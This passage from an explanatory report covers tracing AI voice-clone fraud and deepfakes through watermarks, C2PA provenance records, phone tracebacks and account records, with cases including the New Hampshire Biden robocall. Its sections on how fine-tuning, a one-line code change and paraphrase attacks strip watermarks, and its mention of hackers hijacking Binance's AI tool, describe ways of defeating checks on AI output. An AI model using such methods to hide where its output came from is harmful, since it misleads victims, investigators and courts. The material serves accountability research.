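The police can also use attribution to decide whom to ask. If a classifier ranks three hosted voice services as the most likely sources of a call, the police can ask all three to search their logs for the words the caller used. A wrong guess wastes only a letter and some time. If one of the services finds the request, its account records will be much better evidence than the classifier's ranking.

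## What watermarks and provenance records can identify

A classifier relies on traces that a generator leaves by accident, but developers can make identification much easier by adding a signal on purpose. A watermark is a signal hidden in the image, sound or text itself, which software can read but people normally don't notice. A provenance record is signed data, attached to the file, that describes how the content was made and edited. Both can be very reliable when the tool's maker takes part and nobody tampers with the result. But neither is likely to contain the perpetrator's name, because a watermark usually identifies a tool and a provenance record usually identifies the holder of a signing certificate.

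### How a watermark carries a code

In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) hid a 48-bit code in every picture that an image generator produced. They first trained two neural networks together, one to hide a code in a picture and the other, the extractor, to read it back. During this training, they cropped or compressed the pictures after hiding the code, so that the extractor learned to cope with ordinary edits. They then kept only the extractor.

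Next they chose a code and retrained the generator's decoder, the last part of the model, which turns its internal numbers into pixels. They trained it to make pictures from which the extractor could read the code, while keeping those pictures close to the original decoder's. The retraining used fewer than 500 images and took about a minute on one graphics card.

To test a picture, the developer runs the extractor and counts how many of the 48 bits agree with the code. The test has to tolerate a few wrong bits, because editing a picture can change them. In an unmarked picture each bit should agree half the time, like a coin toss, so the chance that at least *t* bits agree is

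*P*(*t*) = [C(48, *t*) + C(48, *t* + 1) + … + C(48, 48)] ÷ 2⁴⁸,

where C(48, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* bits out of 48. For *t* = 41 this gives

87,825,941 ÷ 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.00000031,

or about 3 in 10 million. A developer that finds 41 matching bits can be confident that its own model made the picture. The formula assumes that the bits are unbiased and independent, and Fernandez and colleagues had to correct their extractor's output to make this roughly true.

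The best-known commercial watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which marks images, video, audio and text. Its designers want the mark to remain readable after someone crops, compresses or screenshots a file (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). In October 2026 Google opened a public website for checking files. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes the site as a way to find out whether content came from Google's AI or a partner's. The partners include OpenAI and Nvidia (Voss, 2026, *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*). Someone who uploads a suspicious picture can learn which company's tools to ask about. If the picture came from a model whose maker has not adopted SynthID, it will have no SynthID mark.

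### Searching a million user codes

*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a service could give each user a different code at registration, store it in a database and hide it in everything the user generates. To trace a picture, the service reads the hidden code and looks for the closest one in the database.

Suppose the service has a million users and compares an unmarked photograph with all their codes. At the 41-bit threshold it should expect

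1,000,000 × 0.00000031 ≈ 0.31

false matches, and there is a 27% chance of at least one. A social network that checked a million ordinary photographs a day against a single code would get a false match about once every three days. If it checked them against all the user codes, about 270,000 photographs a day would match somebody.

The service has plenty of codes, since 48 bits allow 281 trillion combinations, but tolerating errors creates a problem. If up to seven bits can be wrong, each user's code matches 88 million possible readings, and a million users' codes together match more than a quarter of all possible readings.

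The service can require more matching bits, but then it misses more pictures that its users made. When Fernandez and colleagues cropped pictures to half their size, brightened them and compressed them, the extractor still read 92% of the bits correctly on average. The last column of the table uses that figure and assumes that bit errors are independent.

| Code length | Matching bits required | False matches expected among 1 million codes | Edited pictures that still pass |
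|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 41 | 0.31 | 96% |
| 48 | 44 | 0.0008 | 66% |
| 48 | 47 | 0.0000002 | 9% |
| 64 | 59 | 0.0000005 | 59% |

The independence assumption is only approximate. Fernandez and colleagues measured 65% at a threshold equivalent to the second row, which is close to the calculated figure. With 100,000 users and a stricter threshold, they identified the right user for 40% of edited pictures, while the calculation would give 25%. Errors probably cluster in pictures that are hard to mark, such as those with large plain areas. They identified the right user for 98% of unedited pictures and never named the wrong one. They tested 1,000 marked models and extrapolated to larger numbers by adding unused codes.

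A longer code helps a lot, as the last row shows, but the service has to fit 64 bits into the same picture. Hiding more bits, or hiding each one more strongly, tends to change the picture more. When Fernandez and colleagues adjusted training to keep the pictures closer to the originals, the extractor read fewer bits correctly.

Attribution is also more reliable when users' codes differ in many places. If the two most similar 64-bit codes in a database differ in 16 places, the extractor can misread any seven bits and the true user's code will still be the closest. Jiang and colleagues therefore give each new user a code as unlike the existing ones as possible. They found that attribution was almost always correct for unedited pictures, even with 100 million users, and remained accurate after ordinary compression. They acknowledge that current marks do not withstand an attacker who has the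 service's decoder.

### The cost of marking every user

A user code puts a permanent identifier in everything a person makes with the service, including a political cartoon published under a pseudonym or a picture attached to an employee's anonymous complaint. Anyone who can run the extractor could link pictures by the same user, even without the database of names. A service can avoid this by keeping the extractor private, but then victims and courts depend on the service to run it.

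Fernandez and colleagues give another reason to keep the extractor secret, which is that someone with access to it could place one user's code on a picture that the user never made. A court should therefore want confirmation from the service's logs that the account generated something similar at the time. But if the logs are detailed enough to confirm this, the service may be able to find the request without any code. User codes seem most useful when a service keeps account details but deletes prompts and outputs.

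Even a correct match identifies only an account. If the voice-cloning website in the Lyon case had put a user code in its audio, the police could have traced a recording of the call directly to the caller's subscription, but that would not have given them his name if he had signed up with false details.

### How a signed provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software or hardware that creates a record is called a claim generator, and it might be a camera, an editing program or an AI service. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the claim generator combines a set of assertions, a claim and a signature into a unit called a manifest.

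If the Lyon website had followed the standard when it exported an audio file, its software would have written assertions about the file, for instance that an AI tool made it on a certain date. It would also have calculated a hash, a short number computed from the file's data. Changing even one bit of the sound would produce a completely different hash. imgkey's *hard bindings vs soft bindings* explains that the calculation leaves out the part of the file reserved for the manifest, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash. The software would then have put the hash among the assertions, referred to them all in the claim, and signed the claim with the company's private key.

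Someone who receives the file can check it with ordinary software, which takes these steps in C2PA's order:

1. Find the current manifest and its claim.
2. Use the signer's certificate to check the signature.
3. Check the time-stamp, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate.
4. Check the assertions, and the records of any earlier files that went into this one.
5. Calculate the hash again and compare it with the signed one.

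If every step succeeds, the recipient knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. The signature doesn't prove that the assertions are true. A dishonest company could sign a cloned voice as an ordinary recording, and the file would pass all five steps until somebody revoked the certificate. C2PA therefore bases trust on the signer's identity. In this example, the signer is the company that owns the website.

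Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, a separate extension, lets a named person or organisation sign particular statements about a file, independently of the tool's signature. A news photographer might do this to claim credit. A fraudster has no reason to add their own name, but may have reason to add someone else's.

| Evidence in the file | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Watermark with one code for the whole tool | The tool or its operator |
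| Watermark with a code for each user | An account |
| C2PA signature | The certificate holder, usually a maker of software or cameras |
| C2PA identity assertion | A person or organisation that chose to sign |

### Uploads and live calls

Provenance records are easily lost by accident. Social networks commonly remove a file's metadata when a user uploads it, and a screenshot is a new file without the original's provenance record. Even if a platform keeps the record, it usually compresses the image, so the record's hash no longer matches the file. The platform can solve this by signing a new record that refers to the old one, but it has to choose to do so.

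The standard also allows soft bindings, which are watermarks or fingerprints that survive moderate changes. If a picture arrives without its record, a checker can read the soft binding and look up the record in a database. A watermark can therefore survive an upload and lead to a signed record that holds far more information than 48 bits.

Neither a watermark nor a provenance record would have been much use to the mother in Lyon. C2PA recommends creating a manifest at a significant event, such as when someone first creates a file or exports it from an editing program. A live call has no such event, and an ordinary phone line transmits only sound, so it could not have carried a manifest. A watermark in the sound might survive the line, but her phone would have needed to run the right detector for the caller's tool during the call. If she had recorded the call, the police could have tried several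 detectors afterwards. A positive result would have led them to the website and its account records.

Another kind of watermark is added to the original recording instead of by the cloning tool. The son could have put one in his holiday video before posting it. Cloning destroys most such marks, but *VoiceMark* (2025) reports more than 95% accuracy in detecting its mark in cloned speech, compared with around 50% for earlier methods. *LambdaMark* (2026) describes a mark that remained detectable after researchers fine-tuned speech models on marked recordings. These marks could show that a voice is a clone and perhaps which recording it came from, but not which viewer of the video cloned it. They also don't help with the many recordings that are already online.

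### Why a separate watermarking program fails on a downloaded model

Most watermarks in commercial use depend on a program that runs alongside the model or on its finished output. The provider of a hosted service controls that program, but someone who downloads the model can choose not to run it. Fernandez and colleagues point out that the original release of Stable Diffusion included a watermark that users could disable by changing a single line of code.

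A watermark can also link a text to the service that generated it. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a program uses those scores to choose one. In a common type of watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary anew at each step into a "green" list and the rest, and the program slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A text with 90 would be more than six standard deviations above that, so its author almost certainly used the watermarking service.

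A user who downloads a model can choose tokens from its original scores. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the watermark has to be in the model's parameters, so that even the original scores favour the green tokens.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, do this by changing only the last layer of a language model. That layer multiplies the model's internal state *h* by a matrix *U* to produce the scores. They add a second matrix, so that the published model calculates

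(*U* + Δ*W*)*h* = *Uh* + Δ*Wh*.

The extra term raises the scores of the words on one of several green lists, chosen according to the meaning of the text so far. To test a text, the developer calculates how much more probable it is under the marked model than under the unmarked one. The developer must keep the unmarked layer secret, because anyone who has both versions can work out the difference. Developers therefore can't use this method to mark models they have already released.

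### What fine-tuning does to a mark

People who download models usually change them, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive this. They put five kinds of watermark into the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model. Reducing the precision of the parameters to save memory, or removing some of them, did little harm to the marks, but further training did a great deal. The table gives their results for training that adjusts all the parameters, along with two later methods.

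| Text watermark | Further training | False alarms allowed | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five methods (Gloaguen and colleagues) | None | 5% | 81–99% |
| The same five | 2,500 steps on web text | 5% | 10–29% |
| The same five | 2,500 steps on mathematics | 5% | 12–69% |
| OpenStamp, tested on news text | On instructions and answers | 1% | 100% |
| OpenStamp, tested on answers | On instructions and answers | 1% | 70% |
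| OpenMarkX | 300 steps on instructions and answers | 1% | 54% |
| OpenMarkX | 1,500 steps on instructions and answers | 1% | 17% |

With 5% false alarms, a detection rate of 10% is barely better than guessing. The training in these experiments weakened the mark as a side effect, so nobody needed to know that the mark existed. The last two rows, from *OpenMarkX* (2025), show it fading as training continues. Gloaguen and colleagues made marks last longer by training a small model on about nine billion tokens of marked text, but prolonged training on web text still weakened them considerably.

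OpenStamp's lead over earlier methods is smaller than it might appear from the table. Bakshi and colleagues still detected between 78% and 97% of news texts marked with three earlier methods after the models had the same training on instructions and answers, but every method did worse on answers. Gloaguen and colleagues had noticed the same pattern, in which a mark fades fastest in the kind of text on which the user trains the model. This makes tracing harder, because someone who fine-tuned a model on scam conversations would presumably use it to write more of them.

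In one test, watermarks trained into image generators only partly survived fine-tuning. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a 64-bit code into two generators, then used LoRA to fine-tune them on 50 unmarked pictures. After gentle fine-tuning, the extractor still read 82% of the bits correctly from one generator and 76% from the other. After more aggressive fine-tuning, this fell to 70% and 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

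A chance match is thousands of times more likely at 70% than at 82%. An average picture at 82% has about 52 matching bits, which would happen by chance in about two of every 10 million unmarked pictures. At 70% it has about 45, which would happen by chance in about eight of every 10,000. A 70% match might still help an investigator who has one picture and one suspected model, but in a search of a million user codes, that rate would produce nearly 800 false matches.

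Rebuffi and colleagues found that changes to the rest of the generator did not affect a mark in the decoder, where Fernandez and colleagues also put theirs. The mark still depends on the user leaving the decoder alone. Two other methods have worked well despite add-ons and fine-tuning. *LoRA-Key* (2026) puts a mark in a LoRA, and the mark stayed readable on several popular models that other people had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) reports scores above 90% after merging up to four style add-ons into a marked model. So a mark may well survive the casual customising common on model-sharing sites, at least for images.

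There is less evidence on voice watermarks. *P2Mark* (2025) puts a mark in the parameters of speech models and describes it as impossible to remove even when the code and weights are public. Given what happened to the text marks, it would be sensible for independent researchers to test whether this one survives long fine-tuning.

A watermark that survives still identifies only the model, because everyone downloads the same file. The developer could instead give each person a copy with a different code, as Fernandez and colleagues intended with their user codes. Each copy takes a minute to make, so this is practical. But everyone would have to register before downloading, and the code would identify only the first person who downloaded the copy. If that person shared it on a site like CivArchive, anything a stranger made with it would be traced to the original downloader.

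### Whether a watermark can be impossible to remove

All these marks might be removable. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the output noticeably worse, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes, such as light editing. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even when the attacker doesn't know the secret key or the type of mark.

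Their argument starts with the set of all good responses to a prompt, such as every decent 500-word article about a climate summit. A watermark with few false alarms can cover only a small part of this set, since otherwise the detector would flag many articles that people wrote. An attacker who has a marked article can replace it with any other article of the same quality, even one with a different meaning. If small changes can lead from one good article to another, a long enough series of random changes will produce an article that has almost nothing to do with the first and is very unlikely to be marked.

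The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality and so reject changes that make the text worse. The second is that small changes preserve quality often enough, and that a series of them loses its connection with the original text reasonably fast, which mathematicians call rapid mixing. Zhang and colleagues consider both assumptions realistic. They reason that a model that can write a good article should be able to recognise one, and they expect this to become easier as models improve. In their experiments, the attack brought the average detection scores of three text watermarks below the usual threshold for significance, and GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the original texts only slightly higher.

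Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested and disputed both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They took pairs of texts written for the same prompt, altered one of each pair up to a thousand times, and asked language models which text the result came from. Together, the models identified the correct text in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts had not lost their connection with the originals. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human opinions. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or only about 10% counting just the cases where human reviewers agreed that the text was still as good.

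These results are evidence against the attack being a practical threat in 2025, but they don't refute the theorem, which applies only when its assumptions hold. The quality judges were models available in 2024, and better judges would make the first assumption easier to satisfy. In about a quarter of the attacks, the text lost its watermark but was still recognisable as a version of the original.

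*CLUE-MARK* (2024) also proves that if nobody without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones, the mark can't survive every change that preserves image quality. Neither proof rules out marks that survive most of the changes people make in practice. When Bakshi and colleagues had another model paraphrase their marked texts, they still detected the mark in 91% of texts from one language model and 79% from another, with a 1% false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues themselves think weak watermarks are worth having because they make misuse less convenient.

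The dispute over removing watermarks may matter less for tracing fraudsters than it seems to. It concerns an attacker who can get only watermarked output from a powerful model and wants to remove the mark. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that an attacker with an equally good unmarked model could generate something new instead. Many downloadable models add no watermark and are good enough for a fraudulent phone call. Watermarks are more likely to catch people who use a popular hosted service without thinking about being traced. There may be many such people, since many made illegal images with Grok while logged in to their accounts.

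### Proving that genuine media is genuine

People who make fakes can avoid marking them, so another approach is to mark what is real. A camera can sign a photograph when it is taken, and editing software can add a signed entry for each change. PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026) describes this chain of records and identifies Apple as one of the companies now involved. This approach suits people who want to be believed, such as news agencies and insurance claimants, because they have a reason to keep the record intact.

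Checking for a provenance record also doesn't require identifying a fake's author or tool. A newspaper can decline to publish a video that lacks a valid record, whoever made it. But a missing record is good evidence of a fake only when most genuine media has one. Suppose 5% of genuine videos have a valid record and no fakes do. A fake is then only about 1.05 times (1 ÷ 0.95) as likely as a genuine video to lack a record, so a missing record is almost no evidence of a fake. If 95% of genuine videos had records, a fake would be 20 times (1 ÷ 0.05) as likely to lack one.

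Records of genuine media can also mislead. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake, and the signature will be valid because the camera did take that photograph. Some photographers also have good reasons to avoid a record. A witness who films police violence may not want the file to contain the time, place and phone model. If viewers came to distrust all unsigned media, they would also distrust that witness's footage.

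Digital signatures are most useful against fraud when the recipient can insist on them. If Fideuram had accepted powers of attorney and payment instructions only when the law firm had digitally signed them, the fraudsters would have needed the firm's private key as well as an imitation of a lawyer's voice. The check would have stopped the payments without identifying anyone, and it would have worked just as well against a person imitating the voice. But the bank's chairman would have had to insist on the rule during what he believed was an urgent and secret takeover.

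Families don't exchange signed documents, and a signature on the son's holiday video would have shown only that the video was genuine. It would not have stopped the caller from copying his voice from it. The mother needed to verify who was on the phone. She could have asked for a password the family had agreed on in advance, or hung up and called her son's own number, although he was in a lecture and might not have answered.

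## Tracing people through phone, payment and account records

Investigators who identify the person behind a cloned voice usually do so with the same kinds of records they use in any other fraud or hoax, such as records of who paid for the call or registered the email address. The best-documented example is a fake message from President Joe Biden that reached thousands of voters in New Hampshire in January 2024. The authorities knew within 17 days who had ordered it. Almost two years later, the man responsible was still refusing to pay any penalty, and a jury had acquitted him of every criminal charge.

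### The New Hampshire robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, wanted New Hampshire Democrats to hear an imitation of Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, used emails, texts and an interview to reconstruct what he did. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician familiar with AI, on the Saturday before the vote. The magician used ElevenLabs, a hosted voice-cloning service, and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 through the payment app Venmo.

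Kramer gave the recording to Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. He told the company to display, as the caller ID, the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting had made 9,581 calls. Confused voters called the former chair's number, and she complained to the state's attorney general the next morning.

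Kramer texted the magician a link to a news story about the calls, with the message "Shhhhhhh". According to the magician, Kramer also said that nobody could trace the call because the number was fake.

### Following a call from company to company

Kramer was wrong because a false number on the screen does not change the route a call takes. Several phone companies may handle one call, and each can look up which company or customer sent it the call. In the United States, the Industry Traceback Group, a body run by the phone industry, uses these records to trace suspicious calls backwards. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) describes the process. The group first asks the recipient's phone company where the call came from, then asks the company it names the same question, and continues until it reaches the company where the call started or can trace the call no further. The companies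 answer through a shared online portal. Investigators used to need a separate subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, for each company in the chain.

Investigators traced the New Hampshire calls to Lingo Telecom, which had put many of them onto the phone network, and then to Lingo's customer, Life Corporation. The attorney general named both companies on 6 February, 16 days after the calls, in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). The next day, in response to a subpoena, Life told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had used Life's equipment to make the calls for a client, Kramer. The magician went to the press more than two weeks later, and Kramer then admitted responsibility.

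The Industry Traceback Group (2025) traced 3,606 suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, in an average of 4.9 steps each. It also traced 1,408 live scam calls, up from 607 the year before. These are more like the call to Lyon. In 69% of the completed tracebacks, someone warned the caller or cut off their service. The group doesn't report how many tracebacks led to a named person, and a fraudster who loses one phone account can open another.

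Tracebacks fail in several ways. In 2024, 77 phone companies ignored at least three requests each. Some companies said they could not find the call on their networks, and others turned out to be impostors using a real company's name. In about 7% of completed tracebacks, a phone company reported that criminals had taken over a customer's system or account, so the records led to another victim. The group also traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards and can make internet calls look like ordinary mobile calls. The police have to find the box itself to trace these calls any further.

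### Signed caller ID

American phone companies also have to sign the caller information on calls they send over the internet, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts signs a statement about the caller with a private key. The statement travels with the call, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature against a certificate. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), its case against Lingo, sets out three levels of assurance.

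| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number |
| B | It can identify the customer but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad |

As with a provenance record, the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true. Lingo signed 3,978 of the fake Biden calls at level A, the top rating. Its only basis for that rating was a one-page form from 2021, on which Life had ticked a box promising to verify its customers' numbers. The rating made the recipients' phone companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

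Even a false statement identifies the company that signed it, which can help a traceback. The company where the call started had signed it in 65% of tracebacks in 2025, according to *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software. Commsrisk, a trade site, scorns this defence of signing. It points out that phone companies had shown customers green ticks to suggest that signed calls were safe, and argues that officials began to emphasise tracing only after that promise had failed. The criticism of the ticks seems fair, but the signatures are no less useful to an investigator.

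### The voice-cloning account

A separate search started from the recording of the phone call. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that when the reporters ran the recording through ElevenLabs' own detector, it gave a 2% chance that the audio was synthetic or came from the company's software. Pindrop, a voice-security company, removed the noise and silence, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems. It concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. When the reporters ran the detector again on Pindrop's cleaned copy, it reported an 84% match.

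ElevenLabs then found the account and suspended it, according to a person familiar with the matter. All this took less than a week, so the AI evidence led to an account before the attorney general announced the results of the phone trace. Customers had to pay for voice cloning by credit card, so ElevenLabs probably had a good lead to the cardholder's name. Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether the company gave this information to the authorities. On 6 February the attorney general still could not confirm that anyone had used ElevenLabs.

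The ElevenLabs account would presumably have led to the magician, who Kramer said did not know how Kramer would use the recording. Investigators would have needed the magician's testimony, the emails or the Venmo payment to get from him to Kramer. If the magician had run a downloaded model at home, there would have been no ElevenLabs account to trace, but the phone companies' records would still have led to Kramer.

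### A known perpetrator who would not pay

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the offence was serious. Kramer did not contest the fine or pay it, and in December 2024 the FCC referred the debt to the Justice Department. Kramer's fine was the only one the FCC imposed in 2024 under the main robocall and spoofing laws. Neither agency collected any money under those laws that year, and the FCC's list of unpaid fines referred to the Justice Department went back to 2018.

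In June 2025 Kramer stood trial on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. Nobody disputed that he had arranged the calls. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer's lawyers argued the voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not approved the primary. They also said he had not impersonated a candidate, since Biden was not on the ballot and the message did not include his name. Kramer testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI. The jury acquitted him on all 22 counts.

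Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued Kramer. He did not appear in court, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing nationwide. He told a reporter that he would not pay, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The voters therefore have to spend more time and effort to collect, but his refusal doesn't show that he is judgment-proof, since he may have the money.

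Lingo agreed to pay the government $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed. It also promised to check each customer's identity against independent records and to give the A rating only where it had supplied the caller's number itself (Mintz, 2024). Lingo had maintained that it followed the rules and helped to identify the people responsible (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Life and Voice Broadcasting settled with the League of Women Voters and accepted a plan to prevent such calls in future. It was much easier to reach settlements with the companies than with the man who had hired them, although he had confessed.

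### A WhatsApp call from abroad

Several things that made Kramer easy to find would be missing if a stranger overseas used WhatsApp to call the mother in Lyon.

| The New Hampshire calls | A WhatsApp call from abroad |
|---|---|
| Phone companies carried them and took part in tracebacks | The call goes over the internet, outside the traceback system |
| Thousands of people received them, and recordings survived | One person receives it, and probably nobody records it |
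| The companies were American and answered American subpoenas | The messaging company, phone number and caller may be in three countries |
| Kramer was a client of the calling company under his own name | The caller may have rented the number from a stranger |
| The magician knew who Kramer was and spoke to the press | Members of a gang may know one another only by username |

The WhatsApp call should be easier to trace in one respect, because the police can ask one company about it instead of five. WhatsApp can tell them which phone number registered the account, and perhaps which internet addresses it used. But if the caller had rented the number and the internet address, those records would lead the police to two people who had never heard of the mother.

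Ordinary phone calls from abroad can also be hard to trace. The FCC reports that robocallers route calls through foreign internet phone companies, which makes tracebacks harder for American investigators. About half of tracebacks ended abroad in 2020 and fewer than a tenth in 2025, according to TransNexus, but those figures depend on where the phone companies say they are located. More than 30 new companies appeared in tracebacks each month in 2025, and some had registered under stolen identities. In 2026 the FCC proposed making phone companies block calls that arrive without a signature, which might help with foreign calls but would not affect WhatsApp.

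### A school, a cloud company and a cryptocurrency exchange

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to insult Black and Jewish people. He received threats and left the school while the authorities investigated. Forensic experts found signs of AI and of editing, but these did not identify who had made the recording. Detectives traced the email account that had first sent it, and account records connected that account to the school's athletic director. They also found that he had used the school's network to search for AI tools. The police arrested him in April 2024. A year later he accepted a four-month jail sentence under an Alford plea, in which a defendant does not admit guilt but concedes that the evidence could convict him.

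The police had far fewer suspects than they would in an international fraud. The principal had been looking into the athletic director's conduct at work, which suggested a motive, and the director had apparently used an email account that the police could connect to him.

Microsoft had the opposite problem, because its account records listed requests under the names of customers whose access keys had been stolen, rather than the people who made the requests. A group had taken the keys from paying customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets companies use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The group built software around the keys and sold access to others, who used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

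In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court, which allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. Members of the group then speculated about who the defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. By the end of February 2025 Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two in the United States but was withholding their names because of criminal investigations. Two months is very fast for a case across so many countries, but Microsoft had its own logs, a specialised investigations team and enough money to pay for the lawsuit.

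In the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, the deployer of the AI tool was known but was not the wrongdoer. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November 2026, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that hijacking Binance's own tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. A law that held the deployer responsible for the theft would therefore start with Binance, the victim. Binance may have to explain to its customers how hackers took over the tool, but that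 is separate from identifying the thieves.

### Suing someone whose name is unknown

A victim who has only a username can start a lawsuit in the United States by suing "John Doe", then ask the judge for permission to send subpoenas before the case gets fully under way. The first might go to a voice-cloning website for the customer's email address, payment details and login times. If those records contain an internet address, a second subpoena goes to the internet provider that assigned it. Many households may share one address at once, so the provider may also need the exact time and the port number to identify the customer. The victim normally has 90 days from filing the suit to serve the papers on a real person, though a judge can extend this. In England, a court can use a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after an earlier case, to make an innocent company mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing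 disclose similar information.

American judges are more careful about identifying an unknown person who has only said something. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court refused to let a company unmask one of the critics who had posted about it on an internet message board. Under the court's test, the company must try to warn the critic, identify the exact words it objects to and produce evidence for its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the critic's right to stay anonymous. The mother in Lyon would easily pass such a test if she had a recording and a bank statement.

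Cost would be a bigger obstacle for her. Two or three rounds of court orders in different countries could easily cost more than the €8,000 she lost, so in practice she depends on the police.

### Slow requests and deleted logs

The police cannot usually order a foreign company to hand over its records. Traditionally, one government asks another to collect the evidence, a process called mutual legal assistance. The European Commission has put the average wait at about ten months. Within the EU, a European Investigation Order can take up to 120 days. A newer EU regulation, which was due to apply from August 2026, lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to an online service's representative in another. The service has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. A voice-cloning company with customers in France would have to comply even if it were based outside the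 EU, but a seller like Haotian AI would probably ignore the order.

Internet companies may delete their logs during the wait. France requires them to keep some connection data for a year, while American law has no such general requirement. Suppose the French police wait ten months for the website's records, which lead to an internet company in another country, and their request to that company takes another ten months to arrive. If the company keeps its logs for a year, it will have deleted the relevant entry eight months earlier. Police can ask a company to preserve its records while they prepare the formal request, but they have to know which company to ask.

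Cryptocurrency ledgers keep transaction records permanently. Hackers stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, and most of the coins then sat in a wallet that anyone could watch on the ledger. In February 2022, American agents arrested a couple and seized about 94,000 of the coins. They could recover the coins only because they had opened a file in one suspect's online storage account that held the keys to the wallet.

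### How often the police solved fraud before AI

Most fraudsters escaped punishment long before AI could clone voices. In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), the American think tank Third Way estimated that about three in every 1,000 reported cyber incidents led to an arrest. In England and Wales, the national crime survey estimated about 4.5 million frauds in the year to March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Fewer than 5,000 fraud cases led to a charge or court summons that year, or about one for every 1,000 frauds. The comparison is rough, because many victims never told the police, one prosecution can cover many victims, and some charges concerned frauds from earlier years. But even a large error would leave the rate very low.

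Recovering money works better than catching people if the victim acts quickly. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop 3,020 fraudulent transfers worth $848 million, in cases where it thought it had a chance, and banks froze about $562 million (66%). That was equal to about 3% of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year. The *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026) by BakerHostetler, an American law firm that handles such incidents, uses the heading "The Window Closes Fast" for its advice on contacting banks and the police.

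So few cases were solved before AI that it cannot have caused most of the gap. AI may still widen it, since a gang that can produce convincing voices cheaply can attempt more frauds while the number of detectives stays the same. It may also make some cases slightly easier to solve, because a fraudster who uses a hosted tool leaves one more account for the police to find. We cannot tell which effect is larger, because none of these figures separate frauds that used AI from those that didn't.

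### Identity checks and people who need to stay anonymous

Many trails end at a false or rented account, so one remedy is to require proof of identity for phone numbers, messaging accounts and voice-cloning subscriptions. This would stop careless fraudsters and give the police a name in more cases. It would affect organised gangs less, because they can pay someone else to pass the check, as they already do with bank accounts and SIM cards.

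The checks would also affect people with good reasons to hide. A woman who has left a violent partner may need a phone account that he can't connect to her, and he may be a police officer or work for the phone company. An employee who reports a crime at work may be safe only while nobody knows who wrote the email. A promise to keep the names secret would not be enough, because criminals steal identity records. In 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, collected largely to check their ages.

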